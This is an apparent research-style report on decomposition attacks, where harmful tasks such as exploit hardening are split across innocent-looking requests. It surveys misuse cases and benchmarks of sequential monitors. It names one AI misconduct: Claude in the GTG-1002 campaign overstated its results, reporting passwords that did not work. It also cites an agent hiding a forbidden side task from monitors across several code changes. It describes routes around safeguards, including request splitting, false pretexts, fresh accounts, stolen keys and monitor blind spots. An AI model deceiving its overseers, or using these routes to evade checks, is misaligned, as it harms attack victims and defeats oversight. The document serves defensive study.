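The symbol ⊨ here means "is enough to accomplish". The requests together are enough to carry out the attack, though no single one is. A per-message check could therefore judge every request perfectly and still let the whole attack through, so training the same kind of check better won't fix this.

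A monitor can judge only what is in its "view", the part of the record it receives. A per-message check sees only a fragment of the code. A monitor that reads a whole conversation sees more, but it still misses code that the user has spread over several conversations, which is why *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) argues for monitors that reason over groups of users.

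### Why a model that can read the earlier turns may still answer

A chat model is better placed to notice the build-up than a check that reads each message alone, because the model's input normally still includes the exploit built so far. It could in principle judge the result of each request, but experiments suggest that models often don't.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) compared two ways of giving three models the same harmful goals. Either a single message stated the whole goal, or a simulated user followed a plan of about four steps and based each message on the model's previous answers. With the multi-step approach, the harm score rose from 0 to 14.39 percent for GPT-5-mini, from 0.76 to 42.42 percent for Qwen3-4B, and from 9.85 to 86.36 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The two open models are small. The researchers also kept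 only goals that divide naturally into at least three stages, so the figures apply to goals that suit splitting, which probably include hardening an exploit.

*MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) compared disguised requests for malicious code sent in one message with requests split over up to five. GPT-4o's refusal rate was 45 percentage points lower for the split requests, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's was 54 points lower. These models are now old, and GPT-5-mini's much smaller failure rate in the later study may reflect some progress, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

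There are at least three explanations for why a model would comply even when the build-up is visible to it, and they could all be true.

One reason is that refusal training mainly teaches a model to react to the immediate request. If most of the training examples state the harm in a single message, the model learns to recognise harm presented that way. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* starts from this premise, as do Guo and colleagues, who write that refusal-training methods "evaluate turns independently". Both describe existing training this way without testing the claim.

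There is some experimental support, though. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models on about ten thousand malicious coding prompts, many split over several turns. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's average refusal rate rose from 49.0 to 79.8 percent, while its score on ordinary programming tests fell only from 80.1 to 79.3. A model that couldn't follow a build-up probably wouldn't improve so much from more examples. But the tests mixed single and split requests, so part of the gain may be unrelated to build-up.

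*ALTSTEER* (2026) used openly harmful requests and measured a signal inside the model that is associated with refusal. The signal appeared for 93.0 percent of the requests when they stood alone and for 89.5 percent when one harmless exchange on the same topic came first. This small difference is consistent with the signal depending mostly on the latest request, though one exchange is a very short history.

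Husieva and Alvarez (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. They ran three published kinds of multi-turn attack against three small open models and recorded the models' internal states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They subtracted the average state for harmless conversations from the average for harmful ones, then scored new conversations along the resulting direction. These scores separated harmful from harmless conversations better in later turns than in early ones, and generally got worse when the researchers removed the conversation history.

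So the models did represent something about the accumulated harm. Husieva and Alvarez then computed a second direction from successful and failed attacks, as a rough stand-in for refusal, and found that it was only weakly aligned with the first. A model may therefore contain a fairly clear signal that a conversation has turned harmful, yet the signal may have little influence on whether the model refuses. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't alter the signal to see whether refusals changed. They also suggest that the signal may be clearer simply because later messages in these attacks are more explicit.

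The length of a conversation alone doesn't seem to matter. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eight models' refusals on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, in a single turn and over many turns. The rates differed by about six percentage points on average, with four models refusing more often over many turns and four less often. This was not a controlled comparison, according to the paper. Still, it fits the idea that models can refuse a harmful aim in a long conversation if someone has stated it, but have trouble when nobody has.

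A second explanation is that a model treats its earlier answers as settled. By the ninth message, the model is working with code it wrote itself, which may make it less inclined to question that code. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in models' ratings. They asked ten models to rate code and other actions for risk or correctness, with the item either coming from the user in a fresh conversation or appearing in the model's own part of the conversation.

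Models tended to rate the same item as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own work. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code made unsafe by instructions planted in the project's files. The effect depended on where the code stood in the conversation, and telling a model that it had written the code did not produce it. The effect was strongest when the model really had written the code. The bias also favoured faulty work. In a test of correctness, the chance that a model would rate a working piece of code above a faulty one fell from 99 to 92 percent when it was rating its own earlier answer.

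These experiments measured ratings, but a model continuing a conversation doesn't usually rate what it has already written. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found that hiding a model's earlier answers made its internal representation of its final answer look more harmful in some conversations and changed little in others. The bias in ratings is well supported, but the idea that it leads models to keep improving an exploit is conjecture.

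The remaining explanation is that many of the requests look like ordinary debugging. The best evidence for this is old and indirect. *RMCBench* (2024) found that models refused 40.36 percent of requests for malicious code when the request was plain text, but only 11.52 percent when it came with malicious code to complete or translate. The researchers suggested that working out what the code does may leave the model less able to detect the harm. However, the study tested completion and translation rather than debugging, and its programs were openly malicious, not demonstrations of a flaw. Guo and colleagues cite a report of a novice who developed ransomware step by step with a model's help in debugging, which shows that this can happen but not why the model helped.

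Of the three explanations, the focus on the immediate request has the most experimental support, though most of it is indirect. The debugging explanation is the least tested as a claim about how models behave. But part of it needs no experiment, because a check that reads only the message must treat identical messages the same way, whoever sent them.

### Working out the goal from the steps

A developer can give a model all the steps and ask it directly whether they add up to something malicious. This supplies the missing history and, since the model is judging someone else's conversation, removes most of its bias toward defending its own work. Chen, Joshi and colleagues tried this in *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, an early study of 50 tasks for AI agents across eight categories, including disinformation, fraud and harassment.

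The researchers split each harmful task into subtasks that looked harmless. Refusals fell sharply, from 50 to 10 percent for GPT-4o, and the agents still completed a large share of the work. The researchers then had leading models of the time act as monitors and infer from the subtasks whether the user's intention was malicious or benign. The monitors were right up to 86 percent of the time.

That is much better than refusing one task in ten, but at best about one verdict in seven is still wrong. An accuracy figure also combines missed attacks with false alarms, which matter to different people. The monitors judged the same tasks significantly more accurately when the researchers showed them the harmful goal stated openly instead of the steps. The models could therefore identify the goals as harmful, but they had difficulty recognising a goal from its steps.

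Build-up may be easier or harder to detect with exploits than with fraud or harassment, where a monitor has to imagine how separate pieces would fit together. An exploit hardened within one conversation is already in one piece. But judging how dependable it has become may require running it, while recognizing a harassing message takes little expertise.

Chen and colleagues also found that mixing in unrelated harmless subtasks drastically reduced the monitors' accuracy. A user hardening an exploit might add these without meaning to, since any long programming session contains questions about error messages and tidier code. Basic changes to the monitors' instructions and combining several monitors didn't reliably help, and more capable models weren't necessarily better monitors. Later monitors have done better, including the one in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential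 Monitors*, which reassesses the sequence as each new request arrives.

### Why reliability is the hardest case

Some of the three kinds of hardening are easier to spot than others. A request for evasion usually refers to whatever might notice the attack, and a request for delivery usually refers to the people or machines the attack should reach. If those features are recognisable, a per-message check can refuse the request without the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 list both as prohibited uses, so the classifiers don't need to take into account how good the exploit was before. The check will miss requests that leave these features out, and it will also block authorised testers.

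Reliability work contains no warning of misuse. Programs fail on a second computer for many mundane reasons, and finding out why is a large part of software engineering. A request to make an exploit reliable can use the same language as a request to fix a program that prints appointment cards, and the model will often apply the same skills to both.

Suppose, using the invented hazard scores, that two of the eight requests had plainly asked for evasion and delivery, and that each would have added 3. The per-message check would refuse those two. The other six asked for reliability and added 1 each, so the code would still end at 7, well above the cumulative line. If anyone on the internet can reach the flaw, reliable code is most of what an attacker needs.

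Reading the earlier messages can reveal that the program is an exploit, but it may not show whether the user should have it. The dental software company and a thief both want an exploit that works every time, so their conversations could match from beginning to end.

How much this matters depends on what the developer allows. If it blocks all exploit development for ordinary users, as Anthropic intends to do with Fable 5, the check only has to recognise an exploit, and it can refuse the first request to make the exploit more reliable as easily as the last. If the developer allows demonstrations, it has to decide how reliable a demonstration may become. The code stops being a demonstration somewhere between working one time in three and working every time, but there may not be a single request that clearly takes it past that point.

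## Has this happened in real misuse?

Attackers have built malicious software by asking chat models for one small improvement at a time, and at least one has developed an exploit with a model's help and used it on real websites. But no public case shows a user obtaining a harmless demonstration of a flaw and then having a model turn it into a weaponized exploit through requests that each look acceptable. The companies whose models the attackers used reported almost all the known cases.

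### One improvement at a time

The clearest example of misuse through small requests is a case from June 2025. A Russian-speaking actor used ChatGPT to develop malware (malicious software) for Windows and hid it in a fake copy of a popular video game add-on. According to OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025), the actor signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for one conversation about one improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another.

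In one of these conversations, the actor asked for help with a web request that kept failing, a common problem for ordinary programmers. In another, the actor wanted to interfere with a computer's antivirus software, which is much more suspicious. Even a monitor that read every conversation in full would have found only one improvement in each.

OpenAI caught the actor anyway, through what it calls its "scaled cyber abuse detection process". It doesn't explain how this works, but the process may have linked the accounts or just reacted to one of the more suspicious requests. OpenAI banned the accounts and worked with the site hosting the fake add-on to remove it. Some samples of the malware had appeared on VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, so it had probably reached real computers. OpenAI saw no sign of wide distribution, though, and thought the malware's abilities were not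 new. It also noted that the actor had used ChatGPT to work faster, and that this had let OpenAI find the operation at what looked like an early stage.

ScopeCreep's victims installed the malware themselves, believing it was the add-on, so the actor didn't need an exploit to reach them and had no demonstration to start from. The method still resembled exploit hardening, because the actor improved an attack in small steps, some of them meant to evade detection, and kept the steps separate.

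Another Russian-speaking operator, whom OpenAI reported that October, used accounts in nearly the opposite way. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the operator used a small number of accounts and returned to the same code across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development, not just occasional testing. ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious programs, including exploits, so the operator asked for components, such as code for reading stored passwords or disguising a program, and probably assembled them elsewhere.

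OpenAI writes that these components were not malicious unless somebody used them that way outside ChatGPT, which is very close to the definition of a decomposition attack. It is surprising that the operator could get help with disguising programs, because requests for help evading detection should be among the easier ones to recognise. Perhaps the requests didn't mention antivirus products. Software companies also disguise their code to make it harder to copy, so a model has some reason to treat such a request as normal.

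OpenAI doesn't say how it first noticed these accounts, but it saw their users posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. It disabled the accounts and shared what it had learned with other companies. It found no evidence that its models had given the operator abilities unavailable from public sources, but it couldn't check what the operator did with the code.

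That finding matches OpenAI's wider experience. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) concludes that attackers add AI to their old methods to move faster, and do not gain new offensive abilities. This is only partly reassuring about exploits, because saving time could still be enough to make turning a demonstration into a weapon worthwhile.

### Invented reasons and divided work

An attacker can also make a request look acceptable by inventing a reason for it. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked actor who asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on an already compromised system. When Gemini refused, the actor claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag competition, where contestants break into practice systems, and Gemini then gave information that could help exploit the system. According to Google, the actor kept using this excuse over several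 weeks, for exploitation and for other parts of the operation.

The actor first claimed to be in a competition only a message or so after the refused request, so a system that considered both messages together would have had good reason to doubt the claim. Later conversations could start with the claim, with no refused request before it. Google points out that the same questions would have been benign from a real contestant.

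Google disabled the accounts and other resources the actor had used, and strengthened its classifiers and the model. It doesn't say how it identified the actor or whether Gemini's answers led to further damage.

An Iranian state-backed group told Gemini that it was doing a university project or writing a paper, and asked for help with a script for controlling hacked computers. The script contained the address of the group's own server and an encryption key, and Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. Attackers who want a model to repair their code generally have to show it the code, and that code can reveal a good deal about them.

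Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the espionage campaign it calls GTG-1002 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They had also built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude write and run programs, that split each attack into technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the copies didn't have the wider context that would have shown what it was for.

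Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing and checking an exploit, and using it to get into the target's systems. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

In this case, a model did turn a vulnerability into an attack on a real target. But the operators had chosen the target before they had an exploit and intended to break in from the start, rather than starting with a harmless demonstration on their own machine and gradually improving it. They relied mostly on publicly available security tools, with little advanced exploit development.

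The group attacked about thirty organisations and got into a handful of them. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for instance by reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its reports. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent and banning accounts as it found them.

The group's invented reason let it go unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the system sent thousands of requests, several per second. Someone who spends an afternoon improving one exploit would look nothing like this, so Anthropic's detection of the group is little evidence that it would notice that person.

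### Exploits developed with AI in 2026

Later cases involve exploits more directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company cautions that these are its most notable cases and "aren't typical misuse".

The closest public case to the full path involves a French-speaking activist, labelled GTG-50029, who attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks in spring 2026. The activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, which runs many of the world's websites. Claude helped develop and debug the exploit in a single session, and helped build a test environment for it. The exploit then worked on at least four victims' websites.

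Anthropic summarises the session in only a sentence or two. It doesn't say whether the session began with a harmless demonstration, what reason the activist gave, or whether the individual requests looked innocent. Part of the debugging was probably meant to make the exploit more reliable, because the flaw depended on timing and exploits for such flaws often work only some of the time. If that guess is right, someone reading the whole session could have seen an unreliable exploit become a usable one.

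The activist also ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use Claude at a customer's expense. This mixed the activist's requests with those of the keys' real owners, so a check on the customer's identity and history would have found a legitimate customer. The activist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets across the campaign, which also used other methods.

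GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, routinely developed exploits using AI agents, which are models that can run tools and keep working without a person directing every step. The agents looked for flaws in network equipment, wrote exploits, tested them on lab copies of the products, and revised them until they worked. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-day findings in a month, and the group obtained working exploits for several families of equipment. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits this to two undergraduates, but Anthropic says only that two of the operators were students.

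Each revision in such a process is a small change to existing code, so it resembles gradual hardening even if nobody divided the work to deceive Claude. The group separately tried to break into the same kinds of equipment at several government organisations. Anthropic doesn't report whether exploits developed in the lab succeeded there.

Russian espionage operators, GTG-20006, automated evasion instead. Their AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and if so rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group then used the malware, which often reached victims through trickery, in an espionage campaign that targeted more than twenty organisations. In November 2025, Google had described malware that used a cruder version of the idea. Its author meant it to have Gemini rewrite it at regular intervals, but it was unfinished and couldn't compromise a device.

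Anthropic says it disrupted all three operations, but it explains little about how it found them. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos, so the cases don't test Anthropic's stricter rules for Fable 5.

Google found another operation through a server its owner had left exposed to the internet. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, covering a November 2026 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes a system of AI agents on the server that compared software before and after security updates. The system could use the differences to identify the flaw that had been fixed, write an exploit and run it without human help. The server's owner seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

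This system started from a fix rather than an exploit demonstration, but it also turned public information about a flaw into an attack. It used locally hosted models. When a model runs on the attacker's own computer, its developer doesn't see the requests, and the only record may be on a server like this one.

Attackers also appear to be exploiting known flaws more often. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average of zero-days rose from 8 to 11. By subtraction, the number of exploited flaws that were already public rose from two or three a month to six or seven.

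Google thinks it "possible" that attackers are using AI to study security updates and published demonstrations and quickly turn them into weapons. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) says more confidently that AI is helping criminals exploit flaws faster. The counts fit that explanation, but they don't include any conversations with a model. The number of newly disclosed flaws also rose from 5,045 a month in January to 10,740 in August, which may have given attackers more to work with, and other causes could have contributed too.

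### What 832 banned accounts have in common

The largest published analysis of how often attackers use AI for each kind of work is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three Anthropic employees. They examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the activities to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

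Writing malware was the most common single form of preparation, with 560 accounts (67.3 percent). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives the same figure when it discusses preparing for attacks in general. The catalogue's wider category of developing any tool for an attack contained 574 accounts (69 percent). That category includes exploits, so at most 14 accounts could have developed exploits without also writing malware. The number that did both could be much larger.

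Evasion was even more common than malware, with 84.4 percent of the accounts using Claude for some form of it. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used Claude to move between computers inside a network the attacker had broken into. Attackers caught using Claude have therefore mostly used it to prepare tools and make them harder to detect, and at least the second of these is a kind of hardening.

These percentages cover only accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours people who did a lot or stated their purpose. They don't represent all users or all banned users. The classification also doesn't show the order of the requests, so an account that asked for a finished piece of disguised malware could receive the same labels as one that reached it in twenty innocent-looking steps.

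The researchers also scored each account's risk based on the actor's threat profile, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from about 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. Some of it may also reflect real changes in what attackers asked for, since more of the later accounts used Claude for work inside victims' networks.

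### What developers can't see or don't publish

Developers can report only the actors they catch, and the ones in these cases often did something conspicuous, such as sending thousands of requests, asking openly for malicious programs, or pasting in code that contained their own server's address. A patient user who started with a demonstration that only opens a calculator, then asked for a series of ordinary-sounding repairs, might do none of this. Developers would be most likely to overlook this kind of misuse, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

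Developers also don't normally publish the conversations, and they have good reason not to, since a full record could instruct the next attacker and might expose victims' data. But a summary written after the company has identified the attacker can't show how suspicious each request looked when it arrived. Outsiders have to trust the company's claim that a task seemed legitimate, and they can't test another monitor on the same messages.

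Each company also sees mainly what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a growing number of actors who appeared to use several AI models, and the 2026 report of the same name says that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform. If a user got a demonstration from one company's model and had another company's model improve it, neither company would have a record of the whole process. Investigators can also have the finished code but not the requests behind it, as with the zero-day exploit that Google Threat Intelligence Group believes criminals developed with AI.

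The companies also have interests in what they report. A report of a disrupted attack shows that the developer monitors for misuse, and a claim that its model did the work of a whole team advertises the model. OpenAI's conclusion that attackers gained nothing new is convenient for OpenAI. Some details have outside support. For example, Microsoft had published a report in July 2026 on one of the methods used by the Russian group with the self-rebuilding malware. This makes the attacks more credible, but it doesn't confirm how much the AI contributed.

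Threat reports would probably also miss a user who had no plan. To explain their risk score, Guru and colleagues describe a hypothetical inexperienced person who experiments with a coding tool and ends up with an exploit that can spread by itself, without meaning to attack anyone. They designed the score so that such a person would still rate as a concern. This person is similar to the curious user who starts with a demonstration and keeps asking for improvements. Unless that user later attacked somebody, there would be no victim to report it and no criminal group for investigators to trace.

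Gradual hardening may also be rare because attackers have easier options. The people in these cases got what they wanted with stolen keys, a false story about a competition, or a model on their own computer. Someone with any of these has less need to send a well-guarded model a long series of careful requests. That could change if developers close off the easier routes, but they can't control models that attackers run themselves.

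## How well does monitoring the whole conversation work?

In published tests, monitors that read a whole conversation have caught more than nine in ten harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests. But the tests allow far more false alarms than a large chat service could accept, and none appears to measure whether a monitor detects someone turning an exploit demonstration into a weapon.

### How a sequential monitor works

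A sequential monitor is a conversation-level monitor that makes a new judgement each time the user sends a request. It is separate from the chat model, and is often a smaller model with its own instructions. The monitor receives the new request along with the earlier conversation and estimates how likely it is that all the requests together serve a harmful goal. If the estimate is below the developer's threshold, the chat model answers. Otherwise, the service stops the conversation.

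In symbols, if the user's requests so far are *q*₁ to *q*ₜ, the monitor computes a score

*s*ₜ = *f*(*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₜ)

and stops the conversation the first time *s*ₜ reaches the threshold. A per-message check computes only *f*(*q*ₜ).

The dentists example can illustrate this with invented scores and a threshold of 0.7. The request for a note that opens a calculator might score 0.2, and a question about making it dependable might raise the score to 0.3. Once the user has also asked about security products and other people's machines, the score might be 0.9, though no request would have scored above 0.4 on its own. The monitor rescores the whole record rather than adding up scores for separate requests, so the score can also fall, for instance if the user says the surgeries have agreed to a test. The monitor usually can't check whether they have.

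How well a monitor detects exploit development depends heavily on which parts of the conversation it reads. Some sequential monitors read only the user's requests, but when a user hardens an exploit, most of the evidence is in the model's answers, which contain the code.

Rereading the conversation at every turn also costs money. Suppose each request and its answer come to 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Over ten turns, a per-message check reads 10,000 tokens, while a monitor that starts from the beginning each time reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000. Over a hundred turns, the totals are 100,000 and about five million. Pramod and colleagues derive a general formula for this growth and note that the difference tends to be smaller in practice, partly because many monitors judge only some of the messages.

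### The case that monitoring is easy

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* makes the most optimistic argument for monitoring the whole conversation. The researchers built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks for AI agents, image generation and question answering. Each task comes with a version split into steps that look benign. The researchers adapted the harmful agent tasks from AgentHarm, an older test set, and people checked the splits. The agent part contains 582 harmful tasks, each with three to thirteen requests (median seven), and 583 harmless tasks with the same structure. Each harmful task has a label marking the request at which the goal becomes achievable.

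Without a monitor, the split tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87 percent of the time on average. When a small model with carefully written instructions acted as a sequential monitor, the defence succeeded 93 percent of the time. The researchers compared ten models as monitors and found that a small one could beat larger reasoning models if it was given worked examples or allowed to reason step by step. Their monitor also outperformed o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier from Meta. It cost 90 percent less than heavier monitors and added 50 percent less delay.

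The monitor stayed effective when the researchers mixed unrelated requests into the conversation history, unlike the monitors in the earlier 50-task study. The researchers concluded that guarding against split tasks is "surprisingly easy".

That conclusion depends partly on what counts as a success. A harmful conversation counts as caught if the monitor raises an alarm at or before the request that makes the goal achievable, so a monitor that flagged every conversation at the first request would catch all the harmful ones. Readers therefore need the false-positive rate as well as the 93 percent figure to judge whether the monitor would be usable.

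### Newer models without the history

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, detect split tasks without help. It used DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents that work with databases, file storage, messaging and similar services.

Most earlier test sets split up an existing harmful task, which can leave pieces that still look harmful or that no attacker would bother with. DecompBench instead builds attacks from a list of 335 neutral actions an agent could take, such as querying a database or changing a file. It fits specific actions into 101 attack outlines in which each step depends on earlier ones. GPT-4o then described each finished attack as a single request and split that request into three to nine subtasks, six on average.

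Each of seven agents received every task in both forms. In the split form, the researchers cleared the conversation after each subtask to imitate an attacker who uses a new account each time. The agent could see the changes earlier subtasks had made to the files and databases, but not the earlier requests.

| Agent | Refused the whole task | Refused any part of the split task | Completed the split task |
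|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 32.0% |

The two most capable agents, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused somewhat more of the split tasks than the others and completed fewer than most. Kothamasu and colleagues read through the failures and attributed the lower completion rate to overthinking. Across all seven agents, refusals accounted for at most 32 percent of the split tasks that didn't fully succeed. The rest failed because the agent made mistakes, such as using a service incorrectly, which better agents will presumably make less often.

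Separate safety classifiers did no better on individual subtasks. The researchers ran three of them on all 1,522, and each labelled about 97 percent as benign. The strictest flagged about 53. Even if each of these came from a different attack, a filter using that classifier would have interrupted only about one attack in five. The classifiers were of little use against the attacks even though their labels were mostly correct, as a person who checked a sample agreed with nearly all of them.

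DecompBench measures how much protection disappears when nobody can see earlier conversations, a weakness that *Magnet* (2026) considers more important than the number of turns. It doesn't test a conversation-level monitor, because it has no continuous conversation to monitor.

### Catch rates at a fixed false-positive rate

Pramod and colleagues report results with a limit on false positives, which the 93 percent figure does not include. They allowed each monitor to flag at most 10 percent of harmless conversations, then measured the share of harmful ones it caught. Their benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts, including some about a different threat, where a compromised tool gives the agent malicious instructions. For split tasks, they used the 582 harmful and 583 harmless agent tasks from DecomposedHarm. These contain only the user's requests, so they had the open model Gemma 4 write the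 agent's side of the conversation and invent the results of its actions. They also made a harder version of each harmful conversation by inserting harmless requests from other tasks.

The researchers ran 17 monitor configurations. The table shows the four that use Gemma 4 as the monitor, with the ordinary and harder conversations combined. Its last column gives the share of harmful conversations in which the first alarm came at a useful time, after the agent had committed to something harmful and before it had accomplished the goal. For each column, they chose the threshold that gave the best result within the 10 percent limit, so the two figures in a row can come from different thresholds.

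| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations caught | First alarm at a useful time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole history, for the overall goal | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole history, for the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations picked from the history, for suspicious behaviour | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the conversation history reduced the share of attacks the monitor missed from about 22 percent to 4 percent. It also helped other monitor models. On the ordinary conversations, it raised the catch rate from 69 to 88 percent for a very small Qwen model and from 90 to 97 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

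The one-message monitor did surprisingly well, probably in part because it read the agent's messages, not the user's, and the agent usually announced what it was about to do. Many steps in these tasks, such as logging in with somebody else's password, are also harmful by themselves. And Gemma could see the final goal when it wrote the agent's side, so the agent sometimes acted on the goal before the user had asked. Showing Gemma the goal doesn't seem to have helped the whole-history monitor much. When the researchers rewrote 50 harmful conversations without showing Gemma the goal, that monitor caught 40 of them instead of 42. An exploit that becomes more reliable with each answer would contain fewer steps that look bad in isolation, so the one-message monitor would probably do worse on it.

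Some monitors couldn't meet even the generous 10 percent limit. Pramod and colleagues tried nine sets of monitor instructions from the study that called the problem easy. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, four sets gave the highest possible suspicion score to more than 10 percent of harmless conversations, so no threshold could bring them within the limit. At a limit of 2 percent, most of the main configurations failed in the same way.

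A monitor's results can depend heavily on its scoring scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10 on a sample of 290 conversations, so the threshold could not be set between 9 and 10. At 10, it caught 55 percent of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. At 9, it flagged more than 13 percent of the harmless ones.

### Alarms that come too early

Most of the badly timed alarms came too early. The monitor that judged the overall goal often reacted to the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, which the researchers' scoring counts as early. When they made it wait for the agent's message, its share of useful alarms rose from 16.6 to 41.0 percent. Of 21 other early alarms that the researchers examined closely, 18 were on preparatory steps such as drafting a deceptive message, two were on steps that were already harmful, and one had no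 good reason behind it.

For exploits, such alarms may not be mistakes. The researchers' rules for labelling the start of harm exclude anything the agent writes but never sends. By that standard, a finished weaponized exploit in a transcript has done no harm, because the attack happens later, where the developer can't see it. To prevent the attack, the developer has to act while the code is still only text. But a monitor that reacts to early preparation will also tend to stop people at the demonstration stage, including those who only want to report a flaw.

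The monitors also flagged many conversations in which nothing bad had happened. The researchers made copies of the harmful conversations in which the agent refuses the first harmful step. The monitor that judged the overall goal flagged 82 to 99 percent of these copies with nine of the ten models they tried. It often gave the refusal itself a high score, apparently because a refusal to help with fraud is strong evidence that someone asked for that help. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms. A developer might reasonably disagree, since a user who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again.

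### More history or a running record

All the whole-history monitors in the benchmark start afresh each time. A monitor could instead keep a running record of suspicious developments and update it after each message. Pramod and colleagues didn't evaluate such a monitor, but they cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an AI agent hid a forbidden side task by spreading it over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that simply received more of the history missed the side task. The only one that caught it tracked the suspicious build-up from one change to the next.

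The attacker in that study was the agent itself rather than the user, as in the exploit case, but in both cases a harmful program emerges through small changes to existing code. A record would plausibly help with a long programming session, where the few lines that matter can get lost among hundreds of ordinary ones. The monitor that picked out quotations before judging them had the best timing in the table, which fits this idea, but it chose new quotations at every step rather than keeping a record.

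### How much of this concerns exploits

Very little of the evidence is about exploit code. DecomposedHarm has no category for it, and Pramod and colleagues, who reuse the agent tasks, give no separate results for it. DecompBench has a category for attacks on code and the software supply chain, which accounts for 5 of its 101 outlines and at most 13 percent of its finished tasks. The listed examples involve planting malicious code in a company's projects. None of these datasets, as their makers describe them, contains a task in which a user gets a working exploit demonstration and then has a model make it more reliable, harder to detect or easier to deliver. The catch rate for that kind of misuse is therefore unknown.

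The results for other tasks could understate or overstate how well monitoring works for exploits. An exploit stays in one piece, so a monitor may have less to infer than it does with these tasks. But the harmless conversations in DecomposedHarm are ordinary jobs with several steps, which aren't very hard to tell from a plan to steal passwords. For exploits, the harmless conversations would come from professional testers, and a monitor that flags 10 percent of ordinary jobs would probably flag far more than 10 percent of those.

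A useful test set would include conversations that begin with a demonstration the developer allows and end with exploits that vary in how reliable they are, how well they evade detection and how ready they are for delivery, along with matched conversations from authorised work. Somebody would also have to run the code to grade its reliability. Building such a set means deliberately producing weaponized exploits, which may be one reason nobody seems to have published one.

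### Classifiers that read the answer in context

A monitor can also judge the model's answer. Anthropic's earlier system used separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could get around this by scattering a harmful request through a long text, or by getting an answer that looked innocent unless someone read it next to the question. Anthropic's replacement, an exchange classifier, first assesses the user's message, then judges each new portion of the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. It can stop the answer partway through.

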